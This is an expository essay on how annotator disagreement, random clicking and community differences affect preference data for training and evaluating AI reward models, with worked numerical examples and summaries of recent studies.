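If demographic categories are too crude, a developer can look for communities in the labels. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting*, using datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, most of them in African languages. For each pair of annotators, they calculated kappa on the items both had labelled and used 1 − kappa as the distance between them. They then used a standard clustering method to group annotators who were close together, and trained models to predict each group's majority label for an item.

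In 11 of the 15 datasets that allowed the comparison, combining one model per cluster predicted the final labels better than combining one model per annotator. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, the score rose from 24.0 to 51.4 out of 100.

These results don't show that the clusters are communities. The final labels were majority votes, so the test rewarded models for predicting the majority. Much of the gain probably came from having more data per model. One of the 11 Nigerian Pidgin annotators supplied 46% of the labels and another only 4%, and a model trained on so few labels is bound to be weak. Belay and colleagues also based the number of clusters on the smallest number of annotators per item, preferring odd numbers to avoid ties. That choice is convenient for voting but unrelated to how many outlooks exist.

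Clustering by agreement can also mistake careless annotators for a community. Suppose ten annotators all see the responses in the same order, with response A on the left half the time. Four always click on the left, so they agree on everything and form the tightest cluster in the data. The other six read carefully and agree with each other on 80% of items. If the developer then passes these clusters to NUTMEG, it gives the left-clickers a reliability of 1 and the careful readers about 0.77.

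Shuffling the order of the two responses separately for each annotator would expose the mistake, because two people who always click on the left would then choose the same response only half the time. Checking the clusters on new items without shuffling wouldn't expose it, since the left-clickers would still agree.

A developer could also model each annotator individually instead of using groups. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labeled for five kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness. For each concern, an annotator could mark the tweet as expressing the virtue, the corresponding vice, or neither. The researchers added a layer to a language model to adjust its predictions for each annotator.

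| Model | Average score for predicting individual labels |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for every annotator | 62.6 |
| Adds each annotator's tendency to use each label | 66.8 |
| Adds each annotator's response to the content of the text | 72.8 |

The improvement shows that the annotators' differences weren't all random, but predictable differences don't necessarily reflect moral outlooks. Someone who marked every tweet as expressing no moral concern, for example, would be perfectly predictable. The second model performed about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced its learned tendencies with a simple measure of how often each person used each label. The third model's further gain is more interesting because it depends on what the tweets contained. It may still reflect different readings of the categories, since the annotators were identifying the values in a tweet, not endorsing them.

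Two of the annotators had similar tendencies on care and opposite ones on fairness, so a single set of communities for the whole dataset would misplace one of them on at least one of these concerns. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) found that Independents agreed considerably with Republicans about which comments on abortion were offensive, but little or not at all about comments on guns. Defining communities separately for each topic seems better. A developer studying assisted dying could ask annotators a few direct questions about it, group them by their answers, and then check whether the groups agree on new items.

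### Asking annotators to predict each other

Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked people to predict how others would answer, a method they call vicarious annotation. Americans judged 2,310 comments from news channels' YouTube pages, saying how offensive they found each one and how offensive they thought people with other political affiliations would find it. Nearly every comment had judgments from at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents, so the researchers could compare the predictions with each group's own answers.

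If a group has a recognizable outlook, outsiders who understand it should be able to predict its answers. Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups' answers. Democrats and Independents were poor at predicting what Republicans found offensive, even though their predictions agreed more than those of any other pair of groups predicting the third. They seem to have shared a stereotype of Republicans. A developer therefore can't treat agreement among outsiders as evidence of what a community thinks, and should compare predictions with the community's own labels.

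Such comparisons also depend on how much the target group agrees. In Pandita and colleagues' analysis of the same data, Independents' predictions for Republicans matched individual Republicans' answers at 0.163, while Republicans matched each other at 0.139. The difference is small and may be due to chance. But if Republicans barely match each other, it is unfair to fault outsiders for failing to identify a Republican view.

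Predictions could also help identify dissenters whom NUTMEG mistakes for spammers. A developer could ask each annotator what most people in her own community would choose, which these studies didn't do. Someone who rejects her community's view but predicts it accurately on many items has almost certainly read them, since a person clicking at random would predict no better than chance. The developer would have to choose items on which the community's answer varies from item to item, because otherwise an annotator could predict it without reading them.

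A wrong prediction is much weaker evidence. Pandita and colleagues compare their method to the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and an estimate of everyone else's. It relies on people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinion. A sincere dissenter may do the same and assume that her community agrees with her. A developer should therefore use accurate predictions to keep annotators in the pool, but not use inaccurate ones to remove them.

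## Treating each kind of label in training data

Even when there is strong evidence that an annotator clicked at random, what to do with her label also depends on why the developer asked her, because someone helping to check a fact has a different claim to be heard from someone representing the public.

### Why an annotator's answer counts

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. An annotator may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. She may supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Or she may hold authority, as a member of a representative group with some right to decide how the model behaves, even if the developer disagrees.

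Coyne's clearest example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and when hiring annotators, they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's work on the HH dataset is closer to evidence, since the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. Jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues, gives annotators authority. The developer chooses which groups determine how a model classifies a comment, and in what proportions.

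Coyne discusses removing annotators who disagree with other people, but the same reasoning applies to annotators who contradict themselves. Suppose an annotator favours the response defending assisted dying on Monday and the opposing one on Friday. If her job is to apply the developer's view, at least one answer is wrong, and dropping both is ordinary quality control. The same is true if her labels are meant as evidence about a fact. Labels meant as evidence about a community's views are a partial exception, because the community may contain many people who waver, and dropping their labels would make it look more decided than it is.

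If an inconsistent annotator holds authority, dropping her answers may amount to disenfranchisement. A citizen who switches parties between elections still has both votes counted. Some American states once used literacy tests, supposedly a check on competence, to keep Black citizens from voting. A consistency filter could have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. In the PluriHarms data, the annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues measured as less consistent were also more permissive, so removing them would mainly remove permissive votes.

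One reply is that a random click isn't a judgement, so discarding it excludes nobody's view. Coyne accepts limits of this kind, since an annotator with authority over what counts as harmful must still express a reasonable view of it. But this justifies dropping only the labels of people who didn't engage, not those of people who read carefully and were unsure.

Most annotators also probably have no authority to lose. In Coyne's account, authority belongs to a random or representative group, not to a lone annotator, and only if the developer has agreed to respect the group's decisions. Few paid pools meet both conditions, so "disenfranchisement" is too strong a word for most filtering. Still, a developer who filters freely shouldn't present the result as the public's choice. Coyne calls doing so misattribution and warns that it can make responsibility for harm seem to shift from the developer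 to the annotators.

A developer can discard the labels of an annotator who clicks at random without wronging her community, as long as another member replaces her or the developer gives the remaining members' labels more weight. The authority belongs to the group, as it does with a jury, where a court can replace a sleeping juror with an alternate.

The right role for annotators depends on the question. Coyne recommends extension for tone, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies, with a separate pipeline for each. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, extension and authority can both be appropriate, but evidence isn't. Assisted dying seems to be such a question. A developer could therefore choose extension, writing its own policy and training annotators to apply it, but it would then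 have little reason to recruit two communities and ask what they think.

### Matching the treatment to the label

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a treatment for each of their four types of label, but those types leave out effort and abstention. A fuller scheme would look like this:

| Kind of label | In the training data | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-engagement | Drop it, or allow for the chance that it is random | Find a replacement from the same community |
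| Answer to a faulty question | Leave it out | Repair the question and ask again |
| Careful answer without a preference | Count it for neither response | Keep the annotator; add a "cannot judge" button |
| Unstable judgement | Split one vote between her answers | Try another wording |
| Stable disagreement | Keep both sides, with each annotator's community | Choose openly how to combine them |
| "Both unacceptable" | Don't turn it into a preference | Write new responses |

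Developers can drop labels only on narrow grounds. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes a label only if it contradicts itself, such as when the chosen response is graded "normal" and the rejected one "good", and treats the remaining disagreement as real ambiguity. This rule is hard to object to, but it misses every random click that doesn't contradict another answer.

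Some questions are faulty because they leave the annotator's role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have applied company policy, their own values or their community's. The resulting labels mix answers to several questions, which may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. Asking which response best fits company policy, or whether most people would find a response offensive, removes much of the doubt about which standard to apply.

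Giving doubtful labels less weight is harder than it sounds. Suppose 90% of a community sincerely prefers response y1 to y2, but 40% of its labels are coin flips. The recorded share for y1 is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits a lead of 1.05 points instead of 2.2. For this pair alone, multiplying every label's influence by 0.6 changes nothing, because the votes for and against y1 shrink together. If the developer knows the share w of labels that reflect a judgement, she can put it into the formula instead:

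P(label favours y1) = w × sigmoid(lead) + (1 − w)/2.

With w at 0.6, a recorded share of 74% gives the correct lead of 2.2. But w has to be estimated from repeats or factual checks, since many combinations of w and the lead fit the same votes. w may also vary between items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, which many noise-correction methods don't account for. If people also click at random more often on such prompts, a single w for the whole dataset will correct those prompts' labels too little.

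When an annotator's judgement is unstable but she shows other signs of engagement, the developer can split her vote between the two responses. If she chooses A on three of four showings of the same comparison, A gets three quarters of her vote and B gets one quarter. She then has as much total influence as someone who chose A every time. Halving her weight would reduce the influence of any community whose members judge each case separately.

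Saravanan and colleagues propose a simpler rule that assigns one of three actions to each question. If the share of "no preference" answers (alpha) is above a threshold, the developer asks for more information or abstains ("query"). If alpha is low but persistent disagreement (tau) is high, she personalizes. If both are low, she treats the disagreement as noise and averages it away ("denoise"). They prove that she needs both repeats and abstentions to choose reliably.

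This rule needs less information than the table, but it groups cases that should be treated differently. "Denoise" covers both random clicks and honest wavering. "Personalize" would apply to two groups that read "helpful" differently, although fixing the question would be better. "Query" covers ties, which a developer can already use in training, and rejections of both responses, which call for new responses more than for asking the same question again. A single question can also need two treatments at once.

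### When deleting random labels makes things worse

Suppose two equally large communities each supply 100 labels on a pair of responses. Sincere labels favour y1 90% of the time in the first community and 10% in the second, so the true overall figure is 50%. Everyone in the first community answers carefully, but 40 of the second community's labels are random.

| Treatment | Votes for y1 | Result |
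|---|---|---|
| Pool all the labels | 90 + 6 + 20 = 116 of 200 | 58% |
| Delete the 40 random labels | 90 + 6 = 96 of 160 | 60% |
| Delete them and weight the communities equally | Average of 90% and 10% | 50% |

A perfect filter leaves the developer further from the truth than doing nothing. The random labels raised the noisy community's share from 10% to 26%, but they also kept its total at 100 labels. Deleting them corrects the share but leaves the community with 60 labels against 100, and that loss of influence adds slightly more error than the correction removes.

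The filter would have helped if the communities' preferences had been closer. With the noisy community unchanged, filtering beats pooling only if the careful community favours y1 at a rate below 74%. Filtering without reweighting is therefore riskiest on questions where people disagree most.

Equal weighting also makes an imperfect filter much safer. If the filter removes 80% of the random labels and 10% of the sincere ones, the result is 53% with equal weights and 59% without them. If the developer knows that 40% of the noisy community's labels are random but not which ones, she can still calculate its true share as (26% − 20%)/0.6 = 10%. But she would need about 3.6 times as many labels to get the same precision as deleting the random ones.

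The correction assumes that the people who gave the 40 random labels would have answered like the rest of their community. If they clicked at random because they found both responses unacceptable, restoring the community's weight assigns them a preference they don't have. A developer should find out why one community produces so many random labels before correcting for them.

The three-action rule gives "personalize" here. If every sincere annotator would repeat her choice, tau is about 0.77, far above the 0.15 threshold that Saravanan and colleagues used in their simulations. Alpha would be only about 0.07 even if the random clickers spread their clicks over three buttons. Personalizing is reasonable, but the rule leaves the 40 random labels in place. A model for the noisy community would therefore learn that 26% of its members like y1.

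### Where preference datasets divide

How much of this applies to ordinary preference data depends on what annotators disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied examples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators disagreed. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers identified ten sources of disagreement from 100 examples per dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new examples from each dataset and agreed moderately well (a kappa of nearly 0.6). Disagreement over a single example can have several sources.

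| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
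| Factual mistakes and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Different sources of disagreement need different treatment. A prompt with two valid readings is unsuitable for comparing quality, but annotators may agree once someone clarifies it. Length and format are matters of taste that a model can adjust for each user. For factual errors, the developer should check the fact instead of counting votes. Moral disagreement is most likely over refusals, where the developer has to decide whether annotators are applying its policy or helping to set it.

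Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes from the texts and did not have repeated answers from the same annotators. Two long responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader could usually find a sensible reason even for a random split. The table is therefore better evidence of what people could reasonably have disagreed about than of how many actually did.

Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, and it treated pairs of responses that divided annotators much like pairs they agreed on. The average gap between the two responses' predicted scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called it a tie, and 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. A language model trained with these scores would get nearly as much reward for a response that only some annotators prefer as for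 one they all prefer.

They also tested whether reward models could pick out divided pairs, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that give each response a single score, including two large public ones, reached only 0.40 to 0.49.

Their alternative is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the model predicts a mean and a variance, and the difference between two responses' scores determines how people label the pair. A difference of less than half a point is a tie, one of up to 1.5 points is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong one. If the difference averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, 17% slight preferences each way and 23% strong ones each way. A Bradley-Terry model predicts a score difference of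 zero in both cases.

This version scored 0.615 at picking out divided pairs in MultiPref and 0.582 in HelpSteer2, and it predicted which response people preferred as well as the Bradley-Terry models did. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly worse at predicting preferences. These are improvements, but even a model that scores 0.648 ranks an agreed pair as more divisive than a divided one about a third of the time.

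Distributional models are also vulnerable to non-engagement. Someone clicking at random among the five labels would choose each 20% of the time, which is very close to the pattern with a standard deviation of 2. The model can distinguish a shared tie from a split, but it would learn the same wide distribution from random clicks as from two opposed camps. The developer still has to remove non-engaged labels first, using evidence other than disagreement.

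Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. Developers often use language models to compare responses, both for training labels and for benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard judging set-up chose a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

The judge also had consistent leanings. When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, it favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. It gave responses that covered several readings of an unclear prompt an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user to clarify. Newer judges may lean differently, but labels from any single judge will tend to show a uniform preference where people were divided.

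### Ways to combine genuine disagreement

A developer with good reason to think a disagreement is genuine still has to decide how the model should handle it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that population weighting, equal weighting, consensus and protecting the worst-off group express different moral priorities, so predictive accuracy alone can't justify the choice. Any random labels that remain also affect these rules very differently.

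| Rule | Aim | Effect of leftover random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | The highest mean score across people | The noisy community counts for less |
| Worst-off community | The highest score for whoever does worst | The noisy community may count for more |
| Separate models | A reward model for each community | Its model is weaker and more often wrong |
| Several acceptable answers | Keep every well-supported response | Poorly supported responses get through more often |

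**Average reward.** Shirali and colleagues defend averaging on the grounds that choices reveal only differences between scores. Suppose one community scores response A at 2 and response B at 0, while another scores A at 0 and B at 1. A rule that protects the worst-off community by comparing each response's lowest score gives a tie, since both have a lowest score of 0. Adding ten points to both of the second community's scores doesn't change its choices, but A now wins because its lowest score is 2 and B's is still 0. The average favours A by half a point in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem, and they add that counting some people more than others needs a strong justification.

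Averages are still sensitive to noise, because random labels make a group's preferences look weaker than they are. In the worked example, the two communities' sincere preferences give leads of 2.2 points in opposite directions, which cancel out. With the random labels left in, the noisy community's lead falls to 1.05 points and the average favours y1 by 0.58 points.

Direct preference optimization ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win instead of by average reward, and that share depends on how noisy people's choices are. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which halving every score difference in the choice formula, which makes choices noisier, reverses the ranking of two responses even though nobody's scores change. The response with the higher average reward goes from winning 50.7% of its comparisons to 52.3%, while its rival falls from 52.4% to 51.3%. The added noise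 corrected the ranking here, but it could as easily have reversed a correct one.

A developer may still want to protect a minority that averaging would overrule. Under the max-min rule, she trains a reward model for each community, then trains the language model to raise the expected reward of whichever community has the lowest. To compare communities, she has to set a zero point for each one's scores, and that choice affects which community counts as worst off.

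Suppose she sets the score of each community's less favoured response to zero. With accurate scores, the best policy in the worked example gives y1 and y2 equally often, ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If she leaves the random labels in, the noisy community appears to gain only 1.05 points from its favourite response, so the rule compensates by giving that response 68% of the time. The noise therefore increases that community's influence, whereas under averaging the noise reduced it.

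*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) proves that the worst-off community is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its choices most evenly across responses. This can't hold for every choice of zero point on the reward scale, since adding ten points to all of a community's scores changes its reward but not its entropy. Where it does hold, noise is a serious problem, because random labels flatten a community's estimated scores and raise the entropy. If a developer mistakes a cluster of random clickers for a community, max-min training could prioritize people whose labels contain no preferences.

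Max-min also works poorly when the minority is small, because the minority's reward model has little data. Mukherjee and colleagues address this by learning a shared set of traits from the whole dataset, then learning only the weights on those traits separately for each community. In a simulation with film reviews, where the minority made up 1% of the data, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 when the true preferences were known. On mathematics problems, it helped minorities of up to 10% but did worse than separate models at 15% and 20%. The simulated annotators always chose the response with the higher true score, so these results don't show how well either method works with random labels. Sharing traits might dilute the noise in one community's labels or spread it to the others.

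**Separate models.** *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes training several reward models, each for a different segment of the population. This avoids ranking the communities against each other and keeps one community's noise out of another's model. But it also means sound labels from other communities can't correct that noise. If a developer takes the majority of five labels from the noisy community, she gets its preference wrong 11% of the time, compared with under 1% if everyone had answered sincerely. She also has to know which model to use for each user. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

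**Several acceptable answers.** A dataset does not always need to name a winner. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, can be reasonable answers. The study asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not and give a short reason each time. For each of 107 prompts, three of them judged three responses. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three accepted more than one response, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a well-supported alternative.

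That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The written reasons are more convincing, because they show that at least some of the alternatives made sense from a local or cultural point of view.

The format is useful because annotators can reject every response. But three judgements are too few to be reliable when many labels are noisy. If only 10% of a community's sincere members accept a response, it would pass a two-out-of-three vote 3% of the time. If 40% of the labels were random, it would pass 17% of the time. The developer should also count support within each community, since a pooled majority could reject an answer that nearly everyone in a small community accepts.

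### Does filtering improve reward models?

Ghafouri and colleagues showed that filtering annotators changes the labels, but did not establish whether it produces a better reward model. Huang and colleagues later came closest to testing this with a reliability-weighting method, which improved 32 of 36 benchmark results across two datasets, two language models and three training methods. Some of the largest gains came where training had otherwise failed. One training method had cut a Llama model's win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%, and reliability weighting raised it only to 25.6%.

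Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately. Giving contested pairs less weight raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 35.6% to 35.8%, and performance on the harder benchmark fell by about a point. Most of the gain came from using estimated reliability to infer each pair's preferred response, which raised the win rate to 37.5%, compared with 38.3% for the full method. Because the reliability estimate depends on agreement, the results can't show whether the method removed careless labels or sincere disagreement.

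Correcting labels may work better than deleting them. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), on reward models for generated video, reports that performance kept improving as the researchers recalibrated more of the noisy examples, from 150 to 300 and then all of them. The paper treats strong disagreement as a sign that labels don't reflect genuine preferences. This assumption is plausible for questions about whether the action in a video is consistent, but much less so for questions about assisted dying.

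To test this directly, a developer would identify careless labels from repeated items or factual checks, rather than from agreement between annotators, and delete them while keeping each community's total weight fixed. For comparison, she would delete the same number of labels at random from each community. She would then need to score the resulting models against each community's preferences separately, because the overall win rate could rise even if one community were worse off.

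## Treating each kind of label in evaluation data

Scoring a model against each community's preferences works only if the labels reflect those preferences. In training, sound labels on similar pairs can partly make up for random ones, but in evaluation any label error directly affects the score. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, a model that predicts every annotator's real preference will still appear wrong about a tenth of the time. Filtering can instead hide real model errors, because a filter that removes people for disagreeing with the majority also removes the evidence that a model fails a minority.

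Developers use evaluation labels to test whether a reward model or AI judge predicts people's choices, and to rank language models by how often people prefer their answers.

### Four standards for the same answers

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two responses on assisted dying. All 70 members of one community prefer A, and all 30 members of another prefer B. A reward model assigns probability 1 to every annotator preferring A.

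| Standard | What it measures | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Whether the model picks the more popular response | 100% correct |
| Individual annotators | How many people agree with its pick | 70% |
| Full distribution | Whether it predicts the size of the split | 30 points off |
| Each community's distribution | Whether it predicts each community's answers | Exact for one, 100 points off for the other |

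Evaluations usually score models against majority labels, but this can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose annotators split 95% to 5% on 40% of the pairs and 55% to 45% on the rest. One model matches the majority only on the clear pairs, and another only on the close ones. The second model scores higher against majority labels, 60% to 40%, although the average annotator agrees with the first on 65% of pairs and with the second on only 35%.

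*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proves that such reversals can happen and recommends scoring a model against one rater at a time, then averaging the scores. It makes an exception for questions that have a right answer and where every mistake is equally harmful. For those, a developer should find the right answers, at least for a sample of the questions.

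*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) points out that averaging over all the labels pooled together gives prolific annotators more influence, whereas calculating a score for each annotator first and then averaging those scores counts everyone equally.

Two models with similar scores can also make opposite mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had three native speakers of the relevant Arabic dialect judge whether each of 6,731 YouTube comments was sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 against the majority labels, and AraBERT, a smaller model trained on the data, scored 0.771. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments about gender, including religious advice on modesty, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A religious community would notice a much larger difference between the models than their scores suggest.

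Results for a small community are less certain. With 30 labels, the margin of error on an even split is about 18 points either way. AI-generated labels can't make up for a shortage of human labels on their own. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive three age groups found a set of comments. Confidence intervals based on the model's ratings alone contained the group's real average only 12% of the time, compared with 95% when the researchers added a small sample of human ratings. In a similar test on politeness, collecting a larger share of the human ratings from the over-50s, whose ratings the model predicted worst, reduced the error for that group from 13.6 to 11.2 points, though the average error across groups rose slightly.

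### Measuring the distance between two splits

To score a model against a distribution, a developer needs a measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are. A common one is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Imagine flipping a coin to decide whether to draw a label from the annotators' answers or from the model's predictions. The divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the label gives on average about which of the two it came from. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If p is the annotators' distribution, q is the model's and m is the average of the two, then

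JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all possible answers.

The Manhattan distance is simpler. It adds up the differences between the two shares for each answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. Here are both measures when 70% of annotators favour A:

| Model's prediction for A | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.4 |
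| 100% | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.8 |

Suppose 70% of people favour A and 30% favour B. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, predicting that everyone favours A is worse than predicting the reverse split, because it gives no chance to an answer that 30% of people chose. By Manhattan distance, the reverse split is worse. Cross-entropy, an older measure, would be infinite for the 100% prediction unless the researcher capped it. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) dropped cross-entropy from a competition on predicting disagreement. They used Manhattan distance for unordered categories and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. With Wasserstein distance, predicting a 4 when people answered 5 is a smaller mistake than predicting a 1.

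Some papers, such as *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which would turn 0.03 into 0.17. Even when papers use the same version, a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), a group of models had an average divergence of 0.39 from human labels, which is close to the human annotators' divergence of 0.35 from one another and well below the 0.69 for randomized labels.

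Small samples of annotators also add distance. A model that predicted the true 70/30 split exactly would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.41 from the labels of three annotators, 0.22 from the labels of ten and 0.07 from the labels of 100.

### Correcting for random answers

Suppose 70% of annotators favour A, but 20% of the labels are coin flips. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%. A model that predicts the true split looks four points off, while one that predicts 66% looks perfect. If s is the share of random labels, the developer can recover the true share with

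p = (observed − s/2) / (1 − s).

With s at 0.2, this gives (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 70%. If the developer wrongly sets s at 0.3, the result is about 73%, which is still slightly closer to 70% than the uncorrected 66%. At 0.4, the result is about 77%, which is further from 70% than the uncorrected figure.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, use an equivalent formula for surveys in which people choose between two hypothetical options, such as political candidates. They estimate the noise by repeating a question a few moments later. Across eight studies they reran, people made the same choice 73% to 81% of the time. If every label is equally likely to be random, a rate of 75% means s is about 0.29. But if some people click at random throughout and everyone else is perfectly consistent, the same rate means half the labels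 are random. The developer again needs many repeats per person to tell these cases apart.

Each community also needs its own estimate of s. Suppose 70% of one community favours A and 20% of its labels are random, while 75% of another favours A and 40% of its labels are random. The recorded shares for A are 66% and 65%, so the first community wrongly appears to favour A more. When Clayton and colleagues corrected thousands of comparisons between subgroups, the sign of the difference changed in about 5% of them.

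The formula assumes that careless labels are equally likely to favour either response. If the careless fifth always click on the left, and A is always on the left, the recorded share is 76% and the formula wrongly raises it to 82.5%. A more general version replaces s/2 with s × g, where g is the share of careless labels that land on A. Here g is 1, and the general version recovers 70%. The same adjustment would work for people who reject both responses, if the developer knew how they chose. Neither version can correct labels from people who misunderstood the question.

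Honest ambivalence is a harder case. Suppose every annotator leans towards A and chooses it 70% of the time. They will match their own earlier answers 58% of the time. Under the formula used by Clayton and colleagues, that rate implies that 30% of choices are mistakes, and the corrected share for A is 100%. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) would accept that result, because *The Disagreement Deconvolution* aims to recover each person's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often. This makes sense if a system has to make a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment. But a developer who wants to know how torn people are should keep the 70%.

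The correction is also unsuitable for single pairs with few labels. If all ten annotators choose A and s is 0.2, the formula gives 112.5%. The correction works better on averages over many pairs.

### Two pools, one ranking

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how much an evaluation depends on whom the developer hires. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting ties, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In the MT-Bench benchmark, its creators and a pool of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. Yet in both datasets, the six models ranked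 in the same order whichever pool supplied the labels.

Both results can hold because most of the reversals cancel out. Suppose two models are compared 1,000 times and the pools pick opposite winners in 92 of those comparisons. The win rates stay the same if half the reversals favour each model, but one model's win rate rises by nine points if all of them favour it. In MultiPref, switching pools moved the models' win rates by no more than 2.8 points, and the gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points.

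The identical order was also partly luck. Jha calculates that the chance of at least one change in order would be 28% for six evenly spaced models and 86% for ten models over the same range. The real models were not evenly spaced, and Jha puts the chance that the closest pair would swap at 38%. Applying the same method to all the actual gaps gives roughly a 60% chance of some change. Most public leaderboards list many more than six models, so some neighbours are likely to swap if the annotators change.

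Chance alone could produce the 9% figure, so it doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If all four annotators had the same 80% chance of choosing A in every comparison, two unanimous pairs of annotators would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. Regrouping the labels so that each pair of annotators had one expert and one crowdworker would show how much of the disagreement is chance.

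Jha concludes that a ranking of a few well-separated models is safe, but that anything relying on individual labels is not, including training reward models, deciding which pairs to send to human annotators, and validating AI judges. Jha tested only the last of these. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 points more often than with the experts', so a judge's measured agreement with humans depends partly on which humans provide the labels. The order of the answers mattered more. The judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items when the two answers swapped places.

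A stable ranking is also not evidence that two communities agree about assisted dying, since a few prompts on that subject barely affect an average over thousands of comparisons.

### How high a score can go

Annotators who contradict themselves limit the score that an ideal model can reach. Suppose people repeat their choice 68% of the time, as in the small study of ChatGPT users. If everyone is equally consistent on every pair, each recorded choice has an 80% chance of being the person's usual one, so a model that always predicted the usual choice would score 80%. If people are instead fully consistent on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 68%. The ceiling therefore lies between 68% and 80%, and a developer shouldn't expect 95% from any model.

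A model that gives everyone the same answer can't match every annotator when they disagree, which limits how high it can score. Gordon and colleagues calculated this limit for a well-known test of detecting toxic comments, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models reportedly scored 0.95 against the majority labels. Against each annotator's estimated primary label, even a hypothetical model that always gave the majority's answer would score only 0.73.

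For ratings on a scale, researchers often take the square root of the average rating's reliability as the highest possible correlation. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people gave about seven ratings per street image, which put this limit at 0.737. The method treats lasting differences between people as noise, so it is a poor guide to how well a model could predict individuals' ratings.

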